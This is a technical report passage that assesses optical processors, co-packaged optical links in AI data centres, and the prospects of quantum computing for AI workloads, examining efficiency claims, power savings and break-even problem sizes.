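Meyer and colleagues calculate an efficiency of 0.022 TOPS/W, based on a projected power of 2.5 watts. They give 5.65 TOPS/W for Nvidia's H200, more than 250 times as much. They expect the gap to shrink as the core grows, because a wider core performs more operations per converter. They describe a possible 32 × 32 core using four colours of light that would reach 8.2 trillion operations a second, about 150 times the present rate.

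| Machine | Task | Precision | TOPS/W | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 | image, language and game networks | 16-bit shared-scale format | 0.81 | processor package, without host computers |
| PACE, 2025 | optimisation | 1-bit inputs, 7.61-bit average accuracy | – | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | digits, clothing, optimisation | 9-bit weights | 500 | projection for a machine 390,000 times larger |
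| Taichi, 2024 | large diffractive network | – | 160 | optical chip |
| Meyer and colleagues, 2026 | digits, small photographs | about 11% error with averaging | 0.022 | chip and electronics, projected power |
| DUET, 2026 | attention in a small language model | 5 bits | 4.60 to 9.52 | projection with faster modulators |

### How "millions of times more efficient" can be true

The largest efficiency claim is for ACCEL, a vision chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues (2023), in *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks*, report 74.8 peta-operations per second per watt, or 74,800 TOPS/W. Light from the scene passes through etched glass plates and falls on 1,024 sensors. One-bit weights send each sensor's current to one of two wires, where the currents add up. The highest voltage gives the answer, and the chip needs no ADC.

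In the main test, ACCEL sorted photographs into horses, ambulances and wardrobes with 82.0% accuracy. It used 4.38 nanojoules per photograph, while Nvidia's A100 GPU used 18.5 millijoules, about 4.2 million times as much, to reach the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured both figures, which are plausible but describe very different situations.

The GPU processed one picture at a time, with most of its circuits idle. Each picture took 0.26 milliseconds at an average of about 71 watts. A conventional network needs about 22 million operations to match ACCEL's accuracy. At the 0.52 TOPS/W that Chen and colleagues give for GPUs in general, these operations should take about 42 microjoules, so a fully occupied GPU would reduce ACCEL's energy advantage from a factor of 4.2 million to roughly 9,500.

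The operation count has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues count 328 million operations per picture, more than 99% of which happen as light spreads through the glass. A conventional network needs only 22 million to do the same job, and counting only those cuts ACCEL's efficiency from 74,800 to 4,950 TOPS/W. Chen and colleagues publish the lower figure themselves and regard it as the fairer comparison.

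A factor of thousands would still be remarkable, and it may well be real for this task, but it applies only to the recognition step. Suppose a camera uses 1 millijoule per picture for focusing, storage and its radio link, and 42 microjoules for recognition. Using ACCEL for recognition would save about 4% of the total. Chen and colleagues' energy figure includes the laser, the control unit, the weight memory and the analog circuits, but not the device that displayed the test images.

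ACCEL also has an advantage that a language model can't share, because a camera's input is already light. The chip worked even with a phone's flashlight as its only light source, and judged the direction of moving vehicles correctly in 85 of 100 trials. A prompt is stored as digital numbers, which must pass through a DAC and a modulator before light can do any of the arithmetic. ACCEL also stores its small set of weights beside the sensors or in glass, while a model with billions of weights must read them from memory. If arithmetic takes half of a data centre machine's energy, an optical core that used no power could at most halve the total.

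Inconsistent accounting can inflate efficiency claims further. Zhu and colleagues found that published efficiencies for optical prototypes vary by orders of magnitude, even among similar designs, mainly because only some include the lasers, converters and calibration. Precision matters just as much, since a system that computes with one or two bits avoids most of the energy used in conversion but is then compared with GPUs rated at eight bits.

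Optical processors look strongest at doing a small, repetitive part of a job very quickly. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues suggest using them for the first layer of an image network, which slides the same few weights across the whole picture. They combined an optical multiplier for that layer with HERMES for the later ones, and the pair classified images with 97.7% accuracy, about one percentage point below a digital computer.

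In its own account of the processor, Lightmatter writes that data movement would limit efficiency even if computing took almost no energy, and that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. The company now focuses on selling optical links.

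## Optical links between ordinary chips

An optical link has a much easier job than an optical processor because it only has to carry bits from one chip to another. Most fast links use four levels of brightness, each standing for two bits, and error-correcting codes repair the occasional misreading. An 8-bit optical processor has to distinguish 256 levels, which takes about 64 times as much light because the laser power doubles with every extra bit.

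When Lightmatter presented its optical processor in April 2025, it called the work "a look-ahead at what may come tomorrow" and acknowledged that precision takes a lot of energy. It also saw no clear practical way to build a better large memory, which an optical processor would need as much as a GPU does. Optical links avoid both problems and are easier to sell, because customers keep their GPUs and software.

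The start-up Celestial AI estimates that its revenue could reach an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of 2028, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They expect most of that revenue to come from links for Amazon's Trainium 4 chip. They also write that optical-link specialists, including Ayar Labs and Lightmatter, have moved past demonstrations and are choosing designs for mass production.

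### Why large clusters run short of bandwidth

The largest models don't fit in one GPU's memory, so engineers split them across many GPUs, which must exchange results at every step. Most clusters have two networks for this. Inside a rack, copper cables let each of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs send 7.2 terabits a second to its neighbours. Between racks, each sends only 0.8 terabits a second, mostly over fibre, so programmers keep the heaviest traffic inside the rack. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) estimates that the in-rack network accounts for over 80% of a data centre's bandwidth during training.

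Copper limits the size of that fast group. Higher-frequency signals fade faster in a wire, and at 200 gigabits a second per lane a plain copper cable reaches two metres at most. A three-metre cable needs an extra chip to restore the signal. The fast group therefore can't grow beyond one or two racks, and Nvidia is packing its racks more tightly instead. Its planned Kyber rack is four times as dense as the present one, which makes it harder to power, cool and manufacture.

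### Copper, plug-in modules and light beside the chip

The power a link draws is the energy it uses per bit times the number of bits it carries per second:

$$P = E_{\text{bit}} \times B$$

At 1 picojoule per bit, a link that carries 1 terabit a second draws 1 watt. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) applies this conversion to a GPU with 14.4 terabits a second of in-rack bandwidth, twice Blackwell's. At 5 picojoules per bit, about what copper uses, the links would draw 72 watts. At 20 picojoules per bit, they would draw 288 watts, a fifth of the power of a 1,400-watt GPU.

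Most optical links today use pluggable modules, small boxes that slot into the front of a switch. The signal travels 15 to 30 centimetres through the switch as electricity before it reaches the module. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, it loses 22 decibels on the way, so less than 1% of its power arrives. A signal-processing chip in the module reconstructs the signal, and in some modules that chip uses about half the module's power.

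Co-packaged optics convert the signal to light inside the same package as the switch chip. This shortens the electrical path to millimetres, cuts the loss to about 4 decibels (40% of the power arrives), and removes the need for the signal-processing chip. Linear pluggable modules are a compromise that keeps the plug-in box but leaves out the signal-processing chip.

| Link | Energy per bit | Bandwidth in current products | Reach |
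|---|---|---|---|
| Copper cable | about 5 pJ | 7.2 Tbit/s per GPU | 2 metres |
| Pluggable module | 21 pJ | 0.8 to 1.6 Tbit/s per module | across a data centre |
| Linear pluggable module | 13 pJ | 0.8 to 1.6 Tbit/s per module | across a data centre |
| Co-packaged optics | 12 pJ | 51 to 410 Tbit/s per switch | across a data centre |

These energy figures include 5 picojoules for the circuits that drive the link from the chip. The optical part is still improving. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) puts the energy use of co-packaged optics, including lasers, at 6.9 picojoules per bit for 400-gigabit-per-second ports, 5.6 for 800 and 4.4 for 1,600.

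An optical circuit switch steers light directly from one fibre to another, whereas an ordinary switch turns the incoming light into electricity, reads the address on each packet and turns the packet back into light. The circuit switch therefore uses little power and works at any data rate. Each port can reach only one other port until the operator changes the setting, so the switch suits AI jobs with predictable traffic. *Opus* (2026) presents a design that replaces all the electrical switches between racks with optical ones, and estimates that it would need 8.42 times less network power at about half the cost.

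Lightmatter's Passage goes further than co-packaged switches by placing processors on top of a slab of silicon with optical channels. Ordinary links leave a chip along its edge, and APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) estimates that a chip 25 millimetres square can send about 100 terabits a second that way. With Passage, data can leave from anywhere across the chip's area, as *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains. The connections between the slab's tiles are also programmable.

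### What companies ship in 2026

Google already uses optical circuit switches to connect racks of TPUs (*PCCL*, 2025). Co-packaged optics are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the market researcher TrendForce reported that Nvidia had shipped its Spectrum-X switches to selected partners and that Broadcom was still shipping its Bailly switch in small volumes. TrendForce expects large volumes in 2027 and 2028, according to a Taiwanese news report (聯合新聞網, *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現*). Nvidia has announced full production of Spectrum-X, with the cloud companies CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle as first customers (聯合新聞網, *輝達點火 開啟AI矽光時代*).

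The largest known installation belongs to Lambda, which announced in November 2026 that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec with Nvidia's co-packaged switches. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches* describes it as the first deployment at this scale. By Lambda's planning figures, a cluster of 10,368 GPUs needs 216 of these switches. In Lambda's tests, the co-packaged optics delivered the same throughput as pluggable modules, with delays 3.8% to 10.1% shorter, and ran at 36°C instead of 51°C (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*).

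TrendForce names three bottlenecks: the yield of optical engines, the supply of silicon photonics, and advanced packaging. Nvidia's switches use COUPE, a TSMC process that stacks an electronic chip on an optical one, and the switches compete with AI chips for TSMC's packaging capacity. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia turns to silicon photonics to supercharge next-gen AI clusters* that TSMC plans to raise the speed of COUPE engines in stages from 1.6 to 12.8 terabits a second. In the last stage, the optics would sit inside the processor's package.

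Inside the rack, Nvidia is staying with copper for now. Its head of networking, Gilad Shainer, says in 聯合新聞網's *研發走向量產！輝達結盟台積電布局CPO交換器 下半年產能點火* that the company's policy is to use copper wherever it works. Patel and colleagues consider the in-rack network the more important market, since optics could spread one fast group of chips over many racks. They expect Nvidia to wait until its Feynman generation, after 2027, to make that change, because suppliers can't yet deliver the tens of millions of optical connections it would need. Counterpoint Research reports that Nvidia plans to use the same optical hardware in its in-rack switches as in those between racks.

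Co-packaged optics appear to fail less often than pluggable modules, but the evidence is limited. Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* calculates that a site with 128,000 GPUs needs about 655,000 pluggable modules. Meta has found that such modules run for 0.5 to 1 million hours between failures, so roughly 16 to 31 would fail each day at a site of that size. In Meta's test of 15 Broadcom switches, co-packaged optics ran for 2.6 million hours between failures. But that test took place in a laboratory over 11 months and covered 15 million port-hours, which implies only about six failures.

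A technician can replace a pluggable module in minutes, but a fault inside a co-packaged switch can disable 64 ports at once and may mean replacing the whole switch. Nvidia and Broadcom both keep the lasers, the parts most likely to fail, in removable modules outside the package. Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the switch maker Arista, argued in 2025 that linear pluggable modules save about as much power without these complications, and the table's figures of 13 and 12 picojoules support his claim. His case may be weaker for very fast connections, because even the best copper path to the front of the switch loses too much signal. *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (2026) warns that heat, low manufacturing yields and fragile assemblies can cancel out small savings per bit.

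### What a cluster saves

Patel and colleagues estimate that networking takes 9% of the power in a large cluster of Nvidia's GB300 racks. Meta's planning figures are similar. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GPUs, where the network between racks takes 8% to 9%. By the whole-system gain rule, a 9% share sets a low ceiling:

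| Change to the network | Network power saved | Extra computing for the same power |
|---|---|---|
| Co-packaged optics, three layers of switches | 23% | 2% |
| Co-packaged optics, two layers of switches | 48% | 5% |
| Circuit switches, by the *Opus* estimate | 88% | 9% |
| A network that used no power | 100% | 10% |

The saving with two layers depends on switches with many ports. With *k* ports per switch and *L* layers, a network can connect

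$$2\left(\frac{k}{2}\right)^{L}$$

Two layers of 128-port switches can connect 8,192 GPUs, and two layers of 512-port switches can connect 131,072. Nvidia's largest co-packaged switch has 512 ports, which could let many clusters work without a third layer.

Lambda's figures fit this range. Its co-packaged switch draws 3.95 kilowatts instead of 7.0, which saves 658 kilowatts in a 10,368-GPU cluster. That would run about 300 more GPUs, or 3%, because each working GPU needs about 2.2 kilowatts including its share of the server and network, by Patel and colleagues' estimates. Lambda's own figure of 470 extra GPUs counts only the 1,400 watts that each GPU itself draws.

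Patel and colleagues estimate a similar reduction in the cost of the whole cluster, 3% with three layers and up to 7% with two. The savings are limited partly because the switch vendor adds its profit margin to the optics.

The in-rack switches use more power than the network between racks. In Meta's design, they use 9.4 kilowatts for every 36 GPUs, about 17% of the rack's power, while the network between racks uses about 5.6 kilowatts. Most of the in-rack switches' power goes to the switch chips, so replacing copper cables with optical links would save little of it.

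### Many weaker chips instead of a few strong ones

If links were fast enough, a company without access to the best chips might combine many weaker ones. A demonstration led by Peking University seems to support this. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On-chip large-scale all-optical interconnect for ultra-low-latency deep neural network inference*, connected five FPGAs (chips that engineers can rewire for a task) through an optical switch with 16 inputs and 16 outputs. Each chip ran one layer of a network that removes noise from pictures and passed its result straight to the next at 400 gigabits a second. The system processed 1,000 small pictures in 105 microseconds, while a GPU took 15,643. In July Zhang (2026), in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*, described this as more than 100 times faster, with a ninth of the computing resources.

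Both numbers are correct, but the task was a very poor fit for the GPU. At full speed, the GPU would have done the arithmetic in about 12 microseconds. It spent more than 99.9% of its time on other things, mainly moving data to and from memory, according to Tao and colleagues. A GPU that was busy 11% of the time would have matched the optical system. The network was also tiny, since the published operation count implies one 5 × 5 grid of weights per layer, or 125 weights in all.

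The optical hardware worked well. Light lost at most about 5 decibels in the switch, all 20 tested routes carried data without errors, and the FPGAs ran at 94.7% of their theoretical speed. But at full capacity the switch would carry 6.4 terabits a second among 16 chips, less than a single Blackwell GPU sends over copper. Tao and colleagues attribute this limit to the FPGAs, since faster optical transceivers already exist.

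Chinese companies are trying the same approach with much larger machines. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links to connect 384 of the company's Ascend 910C processors, each about a third as fast as a GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the machine was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's rack and drew nearly four times the power. It therefore used more than twice as much energy per operation.

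Better links can't remove that power penalty. By Meta's figures, 150 megawatts could supply 108,000 Nvidia H100s or 86,000 of the newer GB200s, and the GB200s would do 1.9 times as much work. Matching them would take about 205,000 H100s and 285 megawatts. Meta allots 6% of an H100 site's power to the network, so even with links that used no power, the H100s would still need about 270 megawatts.

Software limits the substitution too. A pipeline like Peking University's is efficient when many independent inputs flow through it. A language model can't start a user's next token until the current one has passed through every layer, so for one user most of the chips in a pipeline sit idle. Operators can use the idle chips to serve other users, but this doesn't make any answer arrive faster. In training, all the chips wait for the slowest. Ardestani and colleagues found that slowing a single GPU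 can hold up an entire job, and a machine with five times as many chips has five times as many chances of a fault or a delay.

Replacing a strong chip with several weaker ones works best when a model is writing answers. Memory limits the speed of that work, so a chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory can nearly keep up with a strong one. Several such chips also have more memory than one strong chip. But each still needs high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to get, and links let chips share that memory but don't add any. A chip also reads another chip's memory more slowly than its own. Blackwell's in-rack links deliver 0.9 terabytes a second, while even the older H100 reads its own memory at more than 3 terabytes a second.

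## Quantum computers and the workload of AI

Neuromorphic and optical chips do the same multiplications as a GPU by different physical means. A quantum computer is meant to reach the answer in far fewer steps. Each step is much slower and more expensive than a GPU's, so a quantum computer could help AI only with problems where it saves an enormous number of steps and loading the data doesn't cancel the saving.

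### Qubits and interference

A quantum bit, or qubit, has two possible values, 0 and 1, and a number called an amplitude for each:

$$|\psi\rangle = \alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle \qquad |\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1$$

A qubit has two amplitudes, α for 0 and β for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the amplitudes. Unlike a probability, an amplitude can be negative, so two amplitudes can cancel. A common operation, the Hadamard gate, turns 0 into the amplitudes (0.71, 0.71) and 1 into (0.71, −0.71). After one such gate, a qubit that started at 0 gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, like a tossed coin. After a second gate, the amplitude for 1 has two contributions, 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, while the two contributions for 0 add up to 1. The measurement now always gives 0, whereas a coin tossed twice is still random. Quantum algorithms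 use this effect, called interference, to cancel the amplitudes of wrong answers and reinforce those of right ones.

A group of *n* qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes. Fifty qubits have about 10¹⁵, and a single gate can change all of them. But measuring the qubits returns only *n* bits. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review by Google researchers, points out that a few qubits therefore can't store a huge database, contrary to a popular idea, because nobody could read it all back.

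### Logical qubits and the machines of 2026

Qubits are fragile. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) puts the error rate of current gates at 0.1% to 1%, so a calculation of a few thousand gates will almost certainly go wrong. Spare copies can't protect against these errors, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state.

Error correction instead spreads the state of one logical qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checks whether groups of them still agree. The simplest version protects an ordinary bit by storing 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The machine checks only whether the first two bits match and whether the last two match. If the first pair differs and the second pair matches, the first bit has flipped, and the machine can flip it back without reading the stored value. Quantum codes also run similar checks for errors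 in the sign of an amplitude. An ordinary processor has to interpret the results as they arrive, so every large quantum computer will also need fast conventional chips.

Distance measures the strength of a quantum error-correcting code. A code of distance 3 can correct one error, distance 5 can correct two, and distance 7 can correct three. A code of distance 2 can detect an error but not locate it.

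The best error correction so far comes from Quantinuum's Helios, a machine that uses 98 electrically charged barium atoms as qubits. According to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, its logical memory had about five uncorrected errors per million rounds of checking in October 2026, against 772 for Google's Willow chip. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that errors fell about twelvefold with each increase in code distance, as the number of physical qubits per logical qubit rose from 7 to 19 and then 37.

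If the error kept falling at that rate, six or seven more steps would bring it to about one in a trillion. Each logical qubit would then need roughly 270 to 330 physical qubits, which fits Quantinuum's projection of 100 such logical qubits from about 30,000 physical ones. Today's 98 physical qubits could hold only two logical qubits at distance 7. Computing with logical qubits is also harder than storing information in them. A simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000, over ten times as often as a round of storage.

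Other teams report more logical qubits with weaker protection. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a run by IBM and the University of Chicago with 70 logical qubits and 2,415 operations between pairs of them, which ordinary computers can't practically reproduce. The task was to draw random samples from a circuit chosen for its difficulty rather than its usefulness. The team's own account, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), shows that the 70 logical qubits used only 76 physical ones and that the code detected errors but didn't correct them, although Rojas calls the run error-corrected. The team discarded the runs in which it found errors, which cut the effective error rate tenfold. The final state had a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 would be perfect.

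The company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, also using a distance-2 code, according to *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026). Discarding runs with detected errors doesn't work for long calculations. If each layer of a circuit had a 1% chance of a detectable error, only about one run in 23,000 would survive a thousand layers.

### Quadratic and exponential speed-ups

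Grover's algorithm finds one marked item in an unsorted list of *N* items. It starts with an amplitude of 1/√*N* on every item. Each round flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which adds about 2/√*N* to the marked one. After about 0.8√*N* rounds, a measurement almost certainly gives the right item. A million items take about 785 rounds, while an ordinary search needs 500,000 look-ups on average. Computer scientists call this a quadratic speed-up because the number of look-ups is roughly the square of the number of rounds.

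An exponential speed-up reduces *N* steps to something like log *N*:

| Problem size *N* | Ordinary steps | Quadratic speed-up (√*N*) | Exponential speed-up (log₂ *N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10⁶ | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 trillion | 10¹² | 1 million | 40 |
| 1 quintillion | 10¹⁸ | 1 billion | 60 |

The best-known exponential speed-up for the mathematics of AI is the Harrow-Hassidim-Lloyd (HHL) algorithm of 2009, which solves a system of linear equations *Ax* = *b*. The speed-up requires that the table *A* is mostly zeros, that small changes in *b* do not cause large changes in the answer, and that the machine can load *b* quickly. The answer stays in the amplitudes of the quantum state, so a user can quickly learn one property of *x*, such as a weighted sum, but reading out all *N* entries takes about *N* steps. The weight tables of most neural networks are dense, so they do not meet the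 first condition.

Researchers have also found algorithms for ordinary computers that come close to the quantum ones when the table has a simple enough structure, a result known as dequantization. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that no specific problem is yet known on which quantum linear algebra gives an exponential speed-up from start to finish.

### Getting data in

Quantum algorithms most often lose their speed-up because of the time it takes to load the data. Suppose an algorithm needs 40 steps to analyse a trillion numbers. If the machine must first load them one by one, the total is a trillion and 40 steps, and an ordinary computer could finish in about as many. Grover's algorithm would take even longer, because each of its million rounds would have to go through the whole list again. That makes 10¹⁸ steps, a million times as many as reading the list once.

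For this reason the best uses for quantum computers have tiny inputs. Jain, Dalzell and Hann (2026) note in *Scalable Passive QRAM* that the number in a standard code-breaking problem fits on a sheet of paper, and that the benchmark chemistry problem FeMoco, a molecule, needs only about 180,000 coefficients. A language model needs billions of weights.

Quantum random access memory (QRAM) would remove this obstacle by letting the computer look up many stored values at once, in superposition:

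$$\sum_j \alpha_j |j\rangle|0\rangle \;\rightarrow\; \sum_j \alpha_j |j\rangle|m_j\rangle$$

Each address *j* comes out paired with its stored value *m<sub>j</sub>*. The leading design, the bucket brigade, is a tree of switches. With a million stored values, the tree has 20 levels, and each address opens a path of 20 switches from top to bottom. In a superposition, each address opens a different path, and the controller can't check which switches are on the open paths without destroying the state. It therefore has to send a signal to all million switches on every query.

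An ordinary memory chip avoids this because its switches respond by themselves. To match it, a QRAM would also need to be passive, using little energy for the parts that a query doesn't touch.

Quantum random access memory (QRAM) hardware is at an early stage. A team at Zhejiang University built bucket-brigade QRAMs for 4 and 8 bits, with fidelities of 0.809 and 0.604, according to EconoTimes' *Zhejiang University Team Demonstrates Bucket-Brigade QRAM on Superconducting Chip*. The team's paper, *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory* (2025), calculates that errors would grow only slowly with memory size, but the number of qubits would grow in proportion to it. Protecting every switch with error correction would multiply the number of qubits needed. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) notes that building a QRAM gate by gate in this way removes the quantum advantage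 in many cases, including Grover search.

In October 2026, Jain and colleagues at Amazon's quantum computing centre published a way around part of the problem. Their device connects qubits in a fixed pattern set during manufacturing. Setting one qubit to 1 starts the query, which then runs by itself, and the controller acts on only a number of qubits proportional to log *N*. The team estimates that a wafer 300 millimetres across could hold about 500 megabytes. At that density, one copy of GPT-3, which takes up 350 gigabytes, would fill about 700 wafers, all kept within a fiftieth of a degree of absolute zero.

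Nobody has built the QRAM device, and it needs connections between distant qubits that engineers don't yet know how to make at scale. Its answers would also be too noisy for a long calculation. A known method can distil many noisy queries into a reliable one, but an ordinary computer must then do an amount of computation proportional to the size of the memory. Jain and colleagues therefore say that they have not yet fully justified the assumption, made in many algorithms, that QRAM uses few resources.

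### A handicap of ten trillion

Even if loading data took no time, a quantum computer would have to save enough steps to make up for each step being slower. Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT and TU Wien, estimated this handicap by calculating how much work a dollar buys in one second.

Superconducting quantum computers, the fastest common type, run at about 2 million cycles a second. Error correction slows them about a hundredfold, to roughly 10⁴ logical steps a second, or 10⁵ operations if several qubits work in parallel. IBM and Rigetti rent out small machines at $1.30 to $1.60 a second. An Nvidia H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and rents for $2 to $4 an hour, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations. The ratio is

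$$\frac{10^{18}}{10^{5}} = 10^{13}$$

They break this down into factors of 10³ for slower gates, 10² for error correction and 10⁸ for the greater parallelism a dollar buys on a GPU.

The estimate is rough. The quantum prices are for small research machines that can't run error-corrected programs, and nobody knows what using a large one would cost. Other assumptions favour the quantum side. The comparison treats one quantum gate as equal to one multiplication of 16-bit numbers, though that multiplication takes a quantum computer hundreds of gates. It also sets the constant factors in the algorithms to 1.

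The model then adds two limits. The machine must have enough logical qubits, and a subroutine must finish within a month (a whole training run may take about a year). The time limit matters more than the qubit limit, which is mild because *n* logical qubits can handle a problem of size 2ⁿ for the algorithms studied.

**Search.** With a quadratic speed-up, the quantum computer breaks even when

$$10^{13}\sqrt{N} = N \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = 10^{26}$$

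At that size it would need 10¹³ sequential steps, which would take about 16 years at 20,000 logical steps a second, far over the limit. The model assumes that hardware improves, which lowers the break-even point over time, but Gundlach and colleagues still find that a quantum search for the best training settings would need about 10²⁴ candidates to break even. The largest search for training settings they know of in deep learning ran several hundred experiments.

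**Matrix multiplication.** Multiplying two *N* × *N* tables takes an ordinary chip about *N*³ operations, and a quantum computer with QRAM about *N*²:

$$10^{13} N^2 = N^3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = 10^{13}$$

Large language models use tables with around 16,000 rows and columns (*N* ≈ 16,000). At that size, the GPU does about 4 × 10¹² operations for less than a thousandth of a cent, while the quantum computer does 270 million steps for about $2,700. A table with *N* = 10¹³ would have 10²⁶ entries, about 600 trillion times the number of weights in GPT-3.

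The quantum method also gives only approximate answers, and the computation it needs rises in proportion to the accuracy. Limiting errors to 1 part in 256 would raise the break-even point to about 2.6 × 10¹⁵.

New mathematics has changed this comparison in theory but not in practice. Computer scientists long suspected that ordinary algorithms could get close to *N*² operations, which would have removed the quantum advantage. In November 2026 OpenAI released a preprint with a proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, a computer has checked part of the proof. If the rest also holds, a quantum advantage of *N*² over *N*<sup>2.25</sup> remains, but a quantum computer with the same handicap would break even against such an algorithm only at *N* = 10⁵². *What the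 Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October proof of the upper limit of 9/4 yields no competitive method for a table of any finite size, so chips will go on using roughly *N*³ operations.

A quantum algorithm with an exponential speed-up, one that takes log₂ *N* steps, breaks even when *N* is about 5 × 10¹⁴. That is about 50 times the roughly 10¹³ tokens in the largest text collections, which Gundlach and colleagues expect to more than double each year for the next few years. One possible use is grouping similar documents to remove duplicates, but the known quantum method needs QRAM and data that fall into clear groups.

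Their charts add dates to these results. Each plots problem size against the year, with one line for the largest problem a quantum computer could finish and another for the smallest on which it would beat an ordinary one. Where the first line is above the second, the problem sizes between them are those for which a quantum computer would be useful. An exponential speed-up produces such a region, provided that QRAM exists. For search, the region lies at implausibly large problem sizes. For matrix multiplication, the first useful year falls after 2050 under almost every assumption they tried.

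### If the handicap shrinks

The figure of 10¹³ is a snapshot, so it is worth asking how far it would have to fall. The break-even points move like this:

| Handicap | Search: number of candidates | Matrix multiplication: width *N* | Exponential speed-up: problem size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²⁶ | 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁵ |

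Matrix multiplication breaks even at realistic sizes only in the bottom row, after a billionfold improvement, and an accuracy of 1 part in 256 would require a further 256-fold improvement. A search over 500 training settings would break even only at a handicap of about 22. In the right-hand column, by contrast, a thousandfold improvement would already bring the break-even point below the size of today's text collections.

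Qubits with lower error rates would help. By the formulas Gundlach and colleagues use, a logical qubit with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸ needs about 4,000 physical qubits if one gate in 1,000 fails, and about 900 if one in 10,000 does. The speed of the whole machine rises with the 1.5th power of that saving, so it would run about nine times faster. But a quantum computer with perfect qubits and gates as fast as a GPU's would still have a disadvantage of 10⁸ from parallelism and price. Only much cheaper machines or many more logical qubits per dollar could reduce it.

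The Czech news report *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase* (Lupa.cz) describes work by Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra in which language models redesigned quantum circuits for eight tasks. The redesigns reduced the combined requirement for qubits and running time by factors of 4 to more than 9,100. These large gains bring real circuits closer to the MIT and TU Wien model, which already assumes algorithms with no wasted steps, so they do not change the 10¹³ figure.

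Gundlach and colleagues ran a similar test by multiplying the running times by factors from a thousandth to ten thousand. Changes in favour of quantum computers barely moved the year in which they first become useful for search, but changes against them delayed it considerably. Faster growth in the number of qubits also made little difference, because the limit on running time was usually reached before the limit on qubits. Faster gates mattered most for matrix multiplication.

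GPU progress might stall in the 2030s, which would help quantum computers. If accelerators instead do 30% more work per dollar each year, matching their recent yearly gain per watt, quantum computers would have to improve 14-fold in a decade to keep their disadvantage from growing.

### Running a whole neural network

The strongest theoretical case for quantum AI relies on keeping data in quantum form through several layers of a neural network, rather than speeding up one multiplication at a time. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (Rattew, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for an image network. Earlier proposals read the numbers out after each layer and loaded them again, which lost most of the speedup.

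The output is one random draw from the network's list of probabilities, such as one label for a picture. This avoids the readout problem, because a language model also picks its next token this way.

They proved different speed-ups depending on what the QRAM holds:

| QRAM holds | Speed-up over exact ordinary calculation | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and weights | cost grows with a power of log *N*, instead of *N* | few layers |
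| Weights only | quartic (*N* steps instead of *N*⁴) | few layers, last layer of *N*² × *N*² weights |
| Nothing | quadratic (*N* steps instead of *N*²) | few layers, no dense last layer |

The lower two results rely on the network loading *N* numbers twice and multiplying every number in one copy by every number in the other, which gives *N*² values. An ordinary computer has to calculate each value, while the quantum computer gets them all by putting two sets of qubits side by side.

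With the handicap of 10¹³, the quartic case breaks even at an *N* of only about 22,000, roughly the size of an 85-by-85-pixel colour picture. But the last layer would then have *N*⁴ weights, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, more than a million times as many as GPT-3, and all of them would have to be stored in QRAM. The logarithmic factors raise the break-even size to about 180,000 inputs with a single layer. Without QRAM, the quadratic case breaks even at 10¹³ inputs.

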